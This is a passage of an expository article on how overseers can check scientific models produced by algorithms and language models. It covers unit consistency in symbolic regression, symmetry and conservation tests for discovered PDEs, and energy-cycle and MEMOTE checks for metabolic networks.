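Reissmann, Fang and colleagues (2024) give a figure closer to the effect of units alone in *Constraining Genetic Symbolic Regression via Semantic Backpropagation*. They report that when Wassim Tenachi and colleagues added unit rules to a program that builds formulas symbol by symbol, it found the right formula about three times as often.

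Applying the rules to one operation at a time can miss a contradiction elsewhere in the formula. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, give an example in which the answer must be an area. Two of the five inputs are lengths, and the other three have no units. The program has already split the formula into a product of three unknown functions, only one of which receives the lengths. It then considers replacing the two lengths with their ratio. The local rule accepts this because a ratio of lengths is a valid quantity. But the ratio has no units, so none of the three functions would receive an input with units, and their product couldn't be an area.

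NestyNet-SR therefore solves the unit equations for the whole formula at once, typically in less than a millisecond, and drops such a proposal before fitting it. This again assumes that the unknown functions contain no constants with units of their own. The program recovered all 120 equations in a standard benchmark based on Feynman's lectures when the data had no noise, and about half of them with 10% noise. It had the units of every variable in all these runs, so the scores don't show how much the units contributed. The benchmark also lists constants such as G among the inputs, so a strict policy does less harm there than it would in a search for an unknown law.

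Strict unit checks can also hurt a search in progress. Reissmann and colleagues give the example of the force on an electric charge, which is the charge q times the field E. An evolutionary program might mutate qE into (1 + q)E, which breaks the unit rule but is one small change away from the answer. Discarding it would lose a good starting point. Other programs subtract points for bad units instead, but someone has to decide how many. Reissmann and colleagues repair the formula by working backwards from the required units to the part that needs replacing. An overseer who receives a finished formula does not have this problem and can reject it if its units are wrong.

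### Wrong formulas with balanced units

With noise four times as large as the typical variation in the signal, Cheng and Alkhalifah's program returned

uₜ = −0.002v(u uₓₓ + u u_zz)

which balances but is nothing like the true equation. It balances only because of how they labelled the data. They describe the recordings as pressure but assign u the units of a displacement, metres. If they had labelled it as pressure, the right side would have contained pressure twice and the left side once, with nothing else in the formula to make up the difference, and the check would have rejected it. The same is true of the wrong equations that the program returned in two other very noisy tests. A computer can't detect a wrong label by checking units, because the labels are all it has to go on.

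Checking units can't catch errors in dimensionless quantities, even when every unit is labeled correctly. A formula for kinetic energy passes without its factor of ½, and the check can't show how gravity depends on the ratio of two masses or how a pendulum's period depends on the angle of its swing. In some fields, nearly all the quantities are dimensionless. If every variable in an epidemic model is a fraction of the population, for example, the check applies only to the rates.

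Modellers often defeat the unit check themselves by rescaling their data, which Reissmann and colleagues describe as a common first step in analysis. Dividing every length by a typical length and every time by a typical time leaves only numbers without units, so any formula balances. SYMLANG also rescales its data at the start, so its unit rules can have an effect only if the program records the original units, which its published algorithm appears to do.

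A strict check can also reject a useful formula. Weather services in Canada and the United States calculate wind chill as

13.12 + 0.6215T − 11.37v^0.16 + 0.3965Tv^0.16

where T is the air temperature in degrees Celsius and v is the wind speed in kilometres per hour. No physical theory explains a constant in degrees per (kilometre per hour) to the power 0.16. The formula still works for the conditions it was designed for, and nobody proposes to use it on Mars. An overseer could reasonably approve a formula like this for the range of its data while refusing to call it a law.

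### Checking the constants themselves

If constants may have units, both the true law of gravitation and the rival formula h m₁m₂/r pass the unit check. A checker can still test whether the constants' values are possible and whether they agree across experiments. In the true law, h₁ is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units whatever the masses and distances. In the rival, a fit to data from around 1 m gives h about the same number, but a fit to data from around 10 m gives a tenth of it.

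When a "constant" changes between experiments, it may actually be a variable. The coefficient 3.999 in the early wave equation would have been about 9 in a medium with a wave speed of 3 km/s. Its units, km²/s², also suggest that it is a squared speed.

Xiao and colleagues used this idea on a weight attached to a spring and a damper. They simulated the motion with different masses m, spring stiffnesses k and damping strengths c, and fitted each recording separately. All the fits had the form

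dx/dt = ξ₂x + ξ₃ d²x/dt²

where x is the position of the weight, but ξ₂ and ξ₃ took different values each time. Their units had to be one over seconds and seconds. FIND then looked for formulas for the two coefficients and found ξ₂ = −k/c and ξ₃ = −m/c, which gives the textbook equation. This worked because the researchers knew which properties to vary and had recorded them. A hidden quantity that never changes would have gone unnoticed, as gravity does when every pendulum swings in the same laboratory.

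Constants can also disagree for ordinary physical reasons. Two of the formulas for planetary mass should have the same constant, 1/(4G), but FIND's values for it differ by 8%. Jupiter dominates the fit, and its rapid rotation lowers the gravity at its equator by about that much. A checker who didn't know this might have rejected a correct formula.

NestyNet-SR can do part of this work automatically. It fits one formula to several experiments and determines which constants they should share (such as the strength of gravity) and which may differ (such as the stiffness of each spring). It can also find products and ratios of constants that stay the same when the individual values do not. Ibata and colleagues tested it on real measurements of galaxy rotation speeds. In that problem, one unknown constant converts a galaxy's starlight into mass. They assumed that it was the same for all the galaxies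 and obtained 0.56 ± 0.14 in solar units. Independent models of stars give about 0.5, so the value is at least possible, although the uncertainty is wide.

Constants need checking together, because a fit can make one look right at the expense of another. Take a diode, a component that conducts in one direction, with a small resistance R in series. Near a current I, the voltage rises with the current at a rate of

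R + 0.026n/I

where 0.026 is in volts and n, the ideality factor, normally lies between 1 and 2. With R = 0.05 ohms, n = 1.05 and a current of 0.25 amperes, the rate is 0.16 ohms. A fit with R = 0.13 ohms can match it equally well, and nobody would find that resistance odd. But n then has to be about 0.28, which no ordinary diode has.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, tested simulated data rather than a formula fitted to measurements. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write scripts to simulate a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage, and compared the output with recordings from a real circuit. For one script, GPT-5.2 had the full experimental procedure and used realistic diode constants, including an ideality factor of about 1.05. However, all the voltages the script generated were below 0.3 V, and the behaviour under study starts at 0.3 V.

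Kimuya and colleagues also treat overly close agreement with Ohm's law as a sign of invented data. In the generated data, resistance equalled voltage divided by current to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is a computer's rounding error, while the typical discrepancy in the recordings was 0.006 ohms. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the real circuit had sensors only for voltage and current. Its resistance values must also come from a division, and averaging or rounding could explain the discrepancy.

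Their final standard of comparison is their own "Modified Ohm's Law", I = a e^(R/R₀), where R is the resistance of the short circuit. It passes a unit check, since a is a current and R/R₀ is a plain number. But if R₀ is positive, the current in the formula as printed grows exponentially with resistance. A checker should ask for the sign and size of R₀ before using the formula to judge other people's data.

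## Testing symmetry and conservation in a discovered equation

An equation can have balanced units and still predict different behavior in different places for no physical reason, or allow a quantity that should be conserved to appear from nothing. Physicists have firm expectations about symmetry and conservation, and a checker can often test an equation against them without new measurements. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) surveys such tests, alongside the usual measures of fit, for *partial differential equations* (PDEs), which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies across space. The wave equation in the previous section is one example of a PDE.

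### An equation for laser-made patterns

Extremely short laser pulses can cover a surface with a regular pattern of tiny structures, which engineers use to make it repel water or resist bacteria. One candidate for describing part of this process is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which Mathevon and colleagues use as their running example:

uₜ = −u uₓ − uₓₓ − uₓₓₓₓ

Here u describes the pattern at position x and time t, and each subscript stands for one derivative, so uₜ is the rate of change over time and uₓ is the slope. Each term on the right has its own job:

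- −u uₓ moves each part of the pattern at a speed equal to its own value, so high parts catch up with low ones and fronts steepen.
- −uₓₓ makes bumps grow. With a plus sign, the same term would describe heat spreading out, which flattens bumps.
- −uₓₓₓₓ flattens the finest ripples faster than the second term can build them up.

Together, the last two terms make a small ripple grow at the rate k² − k⁴, where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Ripples longer than about 6.3 units therefore grow, and shorter ones die away. The first term limits the growth by turning long ripples into short ones. The resulting pattern can be chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow into large ones.

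### An extra term that depends on position

Suppose a program returns the same equation with one more term:

uₜ = −u uₓ − uₓₓ − uₓₓₓₓ + x u

The extra term makes growth depend on x, the distance from an arbitrarily chosen origin. The original equation is invariant under translation: if any solution is shifted a distance a to the right, its slopes and curvature shift with it unchanged, so it still solves the equation. With the extra term, a shifted solution instead obeys an equation containing (x − a)u in place of xu, so the invariance is lost.

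Mathevon and colleagues argue that microscope images of the laser-treated surfaces give even a non-expert enough reason to expect this invariance. Anyone who accepts that argument can reject the equation just by reading it.

A comparison with data would also catch this error, so the example is less useful as a warning about fit. At x = 10, the extra term makes u grow at a rate of 10 per unit of time, forty times the fastest growth rate in the true equation. A coefficient of 0.00001 would be more dangerous, because on a strip 22 units long the term by itself would change the pattern by at most about 1% in 50 time units. It would still be just as easy to spot by reading the equation.

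### Reading, deriving and simulating

The simplest way to test invariance is to look for x or t outside the derivatives, which a computer can do instantly. Inspecting the terms is less reliable for other properties. For example, an equation with a term that normally drains energy may not lose energy overall, because another term may put it back.

Some properties have to be derived. For example, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation can be rewritten as

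uₜ = −(u²/2 + uₓ + uₓₓₓ)ₓ

The expression in brackets is a *flux*, the amount of u that flows past each point. Whatever leaves one stretch enters the next, so the total of u on a closed loop never changes, which is a conservation law. The term xu has no such flux because it adds u in one place without taking it from the neighbouring ones.

Mathevon and colleagues state this test more loosely, asking whether the equation can be written as a flux plus a source term. Any equation can be written this way if the source term is unrestricted, just as any formula has balanced units if its constants may have any units. The checker therefore has to decide beforehand which sources the system has.

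The third way is to simulate the equation. To test translation invariance, a checker shifts the starting pattern, runs the equation, shifts the result back and compares it with an unshifted run. Unlike the first two methods, this one needs a tolerance for numerical error, but it also works on a neural network with no formula to read. A similar test runs the equation forwards and then backwards. If the system is dissipative, as heat flow is, the backward run should not recover the starting pattern.

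A simulation can fail to reveal a fault that is obvious from the equation. One of the deliberately flawed equations in the survey contains the term +0.0004u, which makes any nonzero total of u grow by 2% in 50 time units. But in all three starting patterns used with it, the positive and negative values of u cancel exactly, so the total starts at zero and stays there. No run from these patterns can show that the equation breaks the conservation law.

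### Zero residuals and a million data points

A small *residual* doesn't guarantee that a model respects physics, though many researchers treat it as a sign that it does. The residual is the difference between the two sides of an equation after someone puts a solution into it. Mathevon and colleagues give the example of a "solution" that matches the required starting pattern at time zero and the required values at the edges, but equals zero everywhere else. Wherever it equals zero, every term of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is also zero, so the two sides match perfectly even though the pattern has vanished. This isn't a legitimate solution, because the sudden drop to zero has no derivative, but a program that checks the residual only at points after the drop won't detect the problem.

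Penalties for complexity can also fail. Two common scores, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), add a penalty for each term to the misfit, and the equation with the lowest score ranks first. With n data points, the misfit is n times the logarithm of the average squared error. The penalty per term is 2 in AIC and the logarithm of n in BIC.

The running example has 1,024,000 data points, so the penalty for an extra term is 2 in AIC and about 13.8 in BIC. The term improves the AIC score if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.0002%, and the BIC score if it reduces it by more than 0.0014%. Almost any spurious term can reduce the error by that much. Both scores picked the better of two flawed equations in the survey, but that equation also fit the data better.

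The scores also treat each point as independent evidence. The points come from a fine grid over a strip that fits only a few ripples, so neighbouring points carry nearly the same information. Using fewer points would give a more accurate penalty.

### What developers of these programs test

Mathevon and colleagues reviewed how the developers of 36 equation-discovery methods evaluated their results. They checked whether each evaluation covered prediction accuracy, physical consistency, simplicity, performance under new conditions, and agreement with the known equation. By their count, 27 evaluations covered prediction accuracy and 23 covered agreement with the known equation, but only seven covered more than two of the five criteria. Only three covered physical consistency, and only the evaluation of SYMLANG, Baig and Gillani's program, covered all five.

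These counts probably make the field look worse than it is. AI Feynman gets no tick for physical consistency, although it uses units to restrict its search and so has less need to check them afterwards. The PhysPDE method gets no tick for new conditions in the table, although the text describes how its developers tested it with changed boundary conditions. Still, these papers usually report how well an equation fits the data and whether it matches a textbook equation, and the second check can't be used on a newly discovered law.

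### When the better fit extrapolates worse

Mathevon and colleagues ran two programs on simulated data from four known equations to see how much the choice of test matters. PDE-FIND calculates a long list of candidate terms from the data and keeps those with large enough coefficients. DeepMoD works similarly, but it first fits a neural network to the data and takes the derivatives from the network. Both programs' candidate terms included x and t, so either program could return an equation that breaks invariance.

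Each cell below lists the number for PDE-FIND first and the number for DeepMoD second. The training column gives the average error relative to the size of u. The other two columns use a squared error, so numbers can only be meaningfully compared within a cell.

| True equation | Training window | Longer run | New starting pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (simplified fluid flow) | 0.0095 / 0.0073 | 0.24 / 0.016 | 5.2 / 2.5 |
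| Advection–diffusion (drifting smoke) | 0.0083 / 0.12 | 0.071 / 0.005 | 19 / 1.4 |
| Korteweg–de Vries (water waves) | 0.049 / 0.034 | 0.061 / broke down | 0.22 / broke down |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.71 / 0.84 | 39 / 31 | 52 / 27 |

For every equation except Burgers, the program with the better fit did worse in both other tests. Mathevon and colleagues deliberately left the programs imperfectly tuned to get flawed equations to compare, so the results show that such reversals happen but not how often.

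The second row shows how a bad equation can fit so well. The true equation, uₜ = −uₓ + 0.1uₓₓ, describes a puff of smoke that drifts at speed 1 and spreads out. PDE-FIND returned eight terms, three of which add up to

(0.387 + 0.320t − 0.310x) u

In the training data, the puff starts at x = 1.57 and moves at speed 1. The bracket therefore stays close to −0.1 at the puff's centre, where its growth with t nearly cancels its decline with x. If the same puff started two units further along, the bracket would be about −0.72, and these terms alone would halve the puff in one unit of time. Someone who knows that smoke behaves the same way everywhere could rule this out, but the data could not, because they contained only one puff on one path.

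PDE-FIND's version of the Burgers equation contains the terms −0.0144u + 0.0078tu. Over the training window of two time units, these terms shrink u by about 1%. By time 40, they would multiply it by nearly 300 on their own, though other terms partly offset this growth. DeepMoD's version also breaks invariance. Its long-run error stays small because its predictions fade towards zero, as the true solution does, but a new starting pattern exposed the fault.

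According to the survey's introduction, checks of physical properties can also reverse rankings. They couldn't in these experiments, because both programs failed on the first two equations and passed on the last two. The passes included the DeepMoD equation that broke down.

Whether an equation passes also depends on which laws are checked. The Korteweg–de Vries equation conserves the total of u² as well as the total of u. PDE-FIND's version has an extra term, −0.61uₓuₓₓ, which doesn't change the total of u but generally changes the total of u² when a wave is steeper on one side than the other. The survey marks this version as physically consistent.

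The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky results need more caution because the system is chaotic, so even the correct equation fails a long enough test if the starting measurements are slightly off. In the running example, an equation with the right terms and all its coefficients within 2% of the truth had an average error of 48 over 300 time units, while a much worse equation had an error of 61. Two unrelated patterns of typical size would differ by about 53 on the same scale, so by then neither equation was really predicting anything.

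Mathevon and colleagues read this as proof that small inaccuracies have dramatic effects, and they recommend long runs as a central test. For a chaotic system, comparing statistics such as the typical height and spacing of the ripples would be fairer, and the survey suggests similar measures for future work.

### PDE-CHECK

Mathevon and colleagues turn their recommendations into a protocol called PDE-CHECK. For a genuinely new equation, the steps are:

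1. List any physical properties that the equation must have, and check them. If it violates one, stop and reject it as physically inconsistent.
2. Measure its prediction error under the conditions of the training data.
3. Measure its complexity, for example by counting terms.
4. Calculate a score that trades error against complexity.
5. If data from other conditions are available, test the equation on longer runs and new starting patterns, and check that its solutions settle down as the simulation grid gets finer.
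6. Analyse the results and compare the candidates.

When the true equation is known, as in a test of a new program, the user first compares its terms and coefficients with those of the discovered equation, and stops if they match. If they don't, the user checks the discovered equation's physical properties, its predictions and how it performs under new conditions, but not its complexity.

It makes sense to do the physical check first because it often takes little effort and can save all the later work. But the protocol sets no pass mark for the other steps and no rule for combining them, so two careful users could reach different verdicts on the same equation. It also skips the first step if nobody can name a required property, and the fifth if there are no new data. An equation from a poorly understood field could therefore pass on fit and simplicity alone.

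Mathevon and colleagues suggest that, if new data are unavailable, researchers could train a neural network on the existing data and use it to simulate other conditions. They warn that the network's errors would affect the test. The orbit network supports this warning, because its accurate forecasts did not mean it had learned the law. An equation could agree with such a network just because both extrapolate badly in the same way.

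The accompanying software calculates 32 of the survey's measures, but none of its modules checks physical consistency. A computer could do much of this checking, such as searching the equation for an explicit x or testing whether a term can be written as the divergence of a flux, but a person still has to supply the list of laws.

### When the expected symmetry is wrong

PDE-CHECK rejects an equation at the first violation, which is a mistake if the law on the list is wrong. Conservation of parity was a very well-established law that turned out to be wrong. It states that the mirror image of any possible process is also possible, and nearly all physicists assumed this until 1956. That year, Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the evidence and found that it came from electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force. Nobody had tested parity in processes governed by the weak force, such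 as beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron.

Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues tested whether parity holds in beta decay. They cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. In a mirror parallel to the spin axis, the nuclei spin the other way, but the electrons still travel in the same direction along the axis. If parity held, equal numbers of electrons would therefore come out in both directions. In January 1957, the team announced that more came out opposite to the spin. An overseer who applied PDE-CHECK in 1955 with mirror symmetry on the list would have rejected a correct theory of beta decay at step 1.

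Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, built simulated worlds where familiar laws fail on purpose. Language-model agents place test particles in a world, observe their noisy tracks for up to 16 rounds, and then submit a law as computer code with an explanation in words. Three of the 11 published worlds break a symmetry directly:

- In "ether", particles feel a constant push to the north as well as the pull of a central mass, so directions are not equivalent.
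- In "hubble", an outward push grows with distance from the centre, so places are not equivalent.
- In "oscillator", attraction turns into repulsion and back every four time units, so moments are not equivalent.

For the ether world, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a law that conserves momentum, in which all 26 particles attract one another and no direction is special. In the true law, only the central mass attracts anything, and everything drifts north. A checker who insisted on the usual symmetries and conservation laws would therefore have accepted the wrong law and rejected the right one. The proposed law predicted the held-out tracks badly, which exposed the error.

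Two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the oscillator world differed only in their random seed. In one, the agent noticed that velocities were oscillating, asked for longer observations and found the law after four rounds. In the other, it decided early that the force was constant, then chose shorter and shorter experiments, in which the oscillation was too slow to see. After five rounds, it confidently submitted the wrong law. An agent that assumes an invariance can fail to collect the data that would disprove it, much as physicists had not looked for a difference between left and right in beta decay.

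Opus 4.7 solved half of all 22 worlds within five attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved just over a third. Stronger models have since replaced both. The agents' prompt also included a warning that the laws might differ from ours, a hint they would not have in a real laboratory.

The hubble world shows that whether a law breaks a symmetry can depend on how the law is described. Opus 4.7 got full marks for a law in which the outward push comes from the central mass rather than from space itself. That version is invariant under translation if the central mass moves along with everything else. The agent could not move the central mass, so it had no experiment that could distinguish the two versions.

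*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a similar design, with 14 scenes that each change one physical law. It adds a scene with ordinary physics, which can reveal the opposite mistake of reporting a broken law where there is none.

### Scrutiny or rejection

An overseer could treat a violation in these cases as a reason to investigate further, without rejecting the equation outright. Beta decay has produced both an apparent violation and a real one. It first seemed to break the conservation of energy, because the electrons came out with varying amounts of energy and some was always missing. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried off the rest, and physicists detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. The apparent violation came from a missing variable, but beta decay was later found to violate parity for real. Neither always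 trusting the established law nor always trusting the new result would have given the right answer in both cases.

Researchers can start checking a suspect term with existing data. In the Burgers experiment, both programs returned a term in tu, which would mean that the law changes over time. But PDE-FIND gave it a coefficient of +0.0078 and DeepMoD gave it −0.0123. If the term were real, two methods using data from the same simulation should at least tend to agree on its sign. Their disagreement suggests that the term is an artefact. Parity violation passed a much harder version of this test when a different experiment, on the decay of particles called muons, confirmed it almost at once.

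Another option is to test a symmetry before enforcing it, as SYMLANG does. Baig and Gillani's program compares the data run backwards with the data turned upside down, and imposes the corresponding symmetry only if the two differ by less than 5%. It also removes t from the allowed variables if including it doesn't improve predictions on held-out stretches of data. These tests protect against assumptions that the data clearly contradict, but they don't help with small violations or with those that appear only under conditions nobody has measured.

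Scrutiny takes up experts' time, which is already the bottleneck. In the survey's experiments, all four equations that failed the physical check were wrong. For routine screening, I think it is reasonable to reject an equation automatically when the law it breaks has passed many tests in the same kind of system.

 

The list of required laws should record the conditions under which people have tested each one. If an equation breaks a law outside those conditions, a person should review the equation. In 1955, for example, the entry for mirror symmetry would have listed many tests in electromagnetism and none in beta decay.

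## Structural tests for AI-written metabolic networks

Most rules of metabolism require a cell's inputs to account for its outputs. A cell can't build more carbon into itself than it takes in, and it can't gain usable energy without consuming an energy source. These rules are related to the conservation laws in physics, but they hold for every cell in every environment, so a checker doesn't have to decide which of them apply.

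### How a metabolic network predicts growth

A *metabolic network* lists the chemical reactions that a cell can carry out. Researchers derive most of the list from the genome, because genes encode the enzymes that catalyze the reactions. The *stoichiometric matrix*, S, stores the list with a row for each substance and a column for each reaction. Each entry is the number of molecules of that substance the reaction produces (positive) or consumes (negative).

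A second list, v, gives the rate, or *flux*, of every reaction. Multiplying S by v gives the speed at which each substance builds up or runs out. The usual assumption is a steady state, in which neither happens inside the cell:

S v = 0

Many sets of fluxes satisfy this equation. *Flux balance analysis* picks the one that maximises growth, represented by an artificial reaction that consumes building blocks and energy in the proportions a new cell needs. Each flux also has limits, and the lower limit is zero for a reaction that runs in only one direction. To predict growth on acetate, for example, the user allows acetate uptake, blocks all other carbon sources, and checks whether maximum growth exceeds a small threshold. A computer usually solves this in under a second.

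### Three language models and the core of *E. coli*

In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models can write a metabolic network. Their reference was a hand-curated network of the central metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, with 95 reactions and 72 substances. They gave its genes, 20 at a time, to Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked for the reactions. For each reaction, the language model had to give the substances, the number of molecules of each, and whether the reaction is reversible. They repeated this ten times with each language model, producing 30 networks.

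Only 66 of the 95 reference reactions belong to specific genes, so the researchers measured recall against those. A reaction counted only if its substances and numbers exactly matched the curated version. The networks contained 42 to 60 of the 66 reactions (64% to 91%).

The researchers then simulated growth on 14 carbon sources and compared the predictions with laboratory results. They supplied the growth reaction and the other reactions that have no gene. Even so, most of the networks either predicted no growth on any of the sources or had no solution. A few from Gemini and Claude were nearly as accurate as the curated network.

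A network can have high recall and still fail, because a pathway stops working when one step is missing. If growth needs 20 particular reactions and a network includes each with an independent probability of 90%, it includes all 20 only about 12% of the time. GPT's networks lacked two steps of glycolysis, the main route for breaking down sugar. The recall score also didn't depend on whether the language model had marked a reaction as reversible, but the simulation used those labels.

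Tewari and colleagues don't report testing whether the successful networks were structurally sound. They simulated only the reactions that matched the curated network, so the growth test excluded any reactions the language models had invented. Someone modelling a new organism has no curated network to filter with. The task was also easier than most because *E. coli* is so well studied, as the researchers acknowledge, and because the gene list came from the curated network. On the other hand, all three companies have since released stronger language models.

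Matching reactions can still form a faulty network, because the language models also supplied the directions.

### Energy from nothing

Cells carry much of their energy in a molecule called ATP. Splitting ATP into ADP and phosphate releases energy, and rebuilding it takes energy from food. An *energy-generating cycle* is a set of reactions that recharges ATP, or another energy carrier, while consuming nothing.

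Two real *E. coli* enzymes are enough to make one. The first moves a phosphate from ATP to a sugar phosphate (F6P), producing ADP and a sugar with two phosphates (FBP). The second splits that phosphate off again. Running both reactions forwards only wastes ATP. To test for energy from nothing, a checker adds a third reaction that splits ATP directly. The matrix below shows the three reactions without water and hydrogen ions, which also balance.

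| | First enzyme | Second enzyme | ATP splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATP | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADP | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Phosphate | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| F6P | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| FBP | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The F6P row requires the two enzymes to run at the same rate, and the ATP row requires ATP splitting to run at that rate in the opposite direction. If either enzyme can run only forwards, the only steady state has all three fluxes at zero. But if both enzymes are marked as reversible, they can run backwards and recharge ATP as fast as the third reaction splits it. With the limits that Tewari and colleagues used, this could produce up to 1,000 units of ATP without any food. Making this mistake would not lower a language model's recall score.

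The only fault in this example is in the reactions' directions. The atoms balance in every reaction, so checking for lost or gained atoms won't reveal the fault.

Fritzemeier, Hartleb and colleagues (2017), in *Erroneous energy-generating cycles in published genome scale metabolic networks*, describe the test for a whole network:

1. Add a reaction that discharges the energy carrier, like the third column above.
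2. Close every exchange with the outside, so that nothing can enter or leave.
3. Maximise the flux through the added reaction, subject to S v = 0 and the limits on the other fluxes.
4. Require the answer to be zero.

They repeated this for 14 energy carriers and for the difference in proton concentration across a membrane, which cells also use to make ATP. Software can run the whole test using only the network and a list of energy carriers, without growth data.

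The second step has to close every energy source, not just carbon. *Acidithiobacillus*, for instance, gets energy by oxidising sulfur, so ATP production without carbon is suspicious only if the uptake of sulfur compounds is closed too. *Genome sequencing and metabolic network reconstruction of a novel sulfur-oxidizing bacterium* (2023) describes a draft network for it that made ATP with no carbon supply, and the researchers changed 213 reactions to remove the cycles.

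### Why growth data can miss the fault

Free ATP provides energy but no carbon, so a network with an energy cycle still can't grow on a nutrient it can't process. On a nutrient that already supports growth, the free ATP raises the predicted growth rate but doesn't change the prediction of whether growth occurs. That prediction can change only when a nutrient supplies enough material but too little energy.

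When Fritzemeier and colleagues removed the cycles from 223 networks, predicted growth fell in 206 of them, typically by more than 25%. All 223 could still grow in a rich medium, so a yes-or-no growth test in that medium would have given the same result before and after the repair.

An energy cycle can help a network pass a growth test it should fail. The *E. coli* simulations included the energy a cell spends on upkeep, and a network that can't produce that much has no solution. Two reactions with wrong direction labels could form a cycle that supplies the missing ATP, making the network appear to grow.

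Measured growth rates are a more informative test of a network than yes-or-no growth results. In *A Combinatorial Optimisation Approach to Multi-factorial Gap-filling*, Kilby, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2026) built several networks for the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that correctly predicted growth or no growth on all 22 nutrients tested. One of these had a rank correlation of −0.15 with the measured growth, so it ordered the nutrients slightly worse than chance. For *E. coli*, every nutrient in their test supported growth, so a network that always predicted growth would have had a perfect yes-or-no score.

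### How repairs create the fault

Draft networks often can't simulate growth because they are missing reactions whose genes are unknown. *Gap-filling* adds reactions from a database until the model grows, usually choosing the smallest or most plausible set. If the draft lacks energy, gap-filling may favor one reaction that completes an energy cycle over the several reactions of a real pathway. Kilby and colleagues warn that filling gaps for one nutrient at a time can introduce such cycles and false predictions of growth on other nutrients.

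Their own program looks for runaway cycles by checking whether predicted growth exceeds the carbon supply. This catches networks that create matter, but a network that creates only energy could stay below the limit, because the free ATP may only let it turn more of its food into new cells.

Databases make the problem worse when they describe the same reaction in different ways. Fritzemeier and colleagues found one such cycle in 99 of the 195 networks from ModelSEED, a service that builds networks automatically from genomes. In one entry, activating sulfate uses an ATP. In another entry for the same conversion, the reaction runs backwards, which regenerates the ATP and also produces a molecule of GTP, a similar energy carrier. Each turn of the cycle therefore produces a GTP with no energy input.

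Merging networks can also produce a model that creates matter. *Unveiling Metabolic Engineering Strategies by Quantitative Heterologous Pathway Design* (2024) started from the BiGG database's universal network, which has 28,301 reactions combined from 108 networks. Before correction, this network could turn one molecule of glucose into 100 molecules of acetate. Glucose has six carbon atoms and acetate has two, so one molecule of glucose can yield at most three of acetate.

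In *Beyond Action Entropy*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to repair metabolic networks by adding and deleting reactions. Its candidate reactions also number 28,301 and have BiGG names, so they probably come from the same universal list. A repair counts as successful if the predicted growth matches the laboratory results on every tested nutrient. This measure does not include energy cycles, so an overseer would have to test for them separately.

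Language models could add another source of errors because they can suggest reactions missing from existing databases, and these reactions haven't been through whatever cleaning the databases have had. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) presents the ability to suggest such reactions as an advantage, and it may well be one.

### How common the cycles are

Fritzemeier and colleagues tested 350 published networks from three databases and found energy cycles in 238 of them, or 68%.

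| Database | How the networks were built | With energy cycles |
|---|---|---|
| BiGG | mostly by hand | 3 of 79 |
| ModelSEED | automatically | 185 of 195 |
| MetaNetX | collected from various sources | 50 of 76 |

MetaNetX draws on the other two databases, so the total matters less than the contrast between hand-built and automatic networks. BiGG's number is also small partly because of earlier repairs. The developers of one *E. coli* network had switched off six reactions to stop it making energy from nothing, and when Fritzemeier and colleagues switched them back on, two energy-generating cycles appeared.

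An automatic search removed every cycle from 223 of the 238 faulty networks, usually by making no more than five reversible reactions irreversible. However, the search often proposed deleting the enzyme that makes most of the ATP in respiration, which would stop the cycle but also much of the cell's real metabolism. The researchers had to rerun the search with that enzyme protected.

A failed test doesn't prove any single reaction is wrong. As Fritzemeier and colleagues point out, one half of a cycle may be possible in one environment and the other half in another. But ordinary flux balance analysis runs both halves together, so its growth predictions from that network are unreliable.

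More recent papers describe the same problem. In *Reconstruction of a Genome-Scale Metabolic Network for Shewanella oneidensis MR-1* (2022), the first version of the network made ATP at a rate of 1,000, the software's upper limit. Correcting the directions of 92 reactions reduced the rate to 31.3. The ModelSEED pipeline now has an option to correct ATP production. *A metabolic model of the leaf-associated bacterium Paraburkholderia dioscoreae* (2026) used this option but still manually checked every reaction whose flux came close to the limit.

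### MEMOTE

*MEMOTE for standardized genome-scale metabolic model testing* (Lieven, Beber and colleagues, 2020) describes a free program that combines many such checks. MEMOTE tests whether a network can grow and make the building blocks of a cell, whether it produces energy from nothing, and whether it contains reactions that can never run. It also checks that names and labels follow common standards. Researchers can add their own growth data and have the tests rerun after every edit.

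One of its tests checks for contradictions in mass, even when the chemical formulas are missing. Suppose a network contains the reactions A → B and A → 2B. The first requires A and B to have the same mass, and the second requires A to have twice the mass of B. No positive masses satisfy both, so at least one reaction must be wrong.

Lieven and colleagues ran MEMOTE on 10,780 networks from seven collections. Networks from modern automatic pipelines were free of these contradictions. Quality varied much more among other published networks, about 70% of which had at least one unbalanced substance. The pipelines probably did better because they pick reactions from an already cleaned database. A language model that writes its own reactions doesn't have that protection.

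MEMOTE also gives each network an overall score, which an overseer shouldn't use as a pass mark. In *Evaluation of Genome-Scale Model Reconstruction Strategies for Lentilactobacillus kefiri DH5* (2025), the highest-scoring network had 343 reactions with unbalanced electric charge and 532 gap-filled reactions with no associated gene. It scored well mainly because it was thoroughly labelled. Lieven and colleagues give consistency more weight than most of the labelling tests, but in a weighted average, good labels can still offset chemical errors. It would be safer to require first that the reactions balance and that the network can't make energy from nothing, and to look at the score afterwards.

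### Missing reactions

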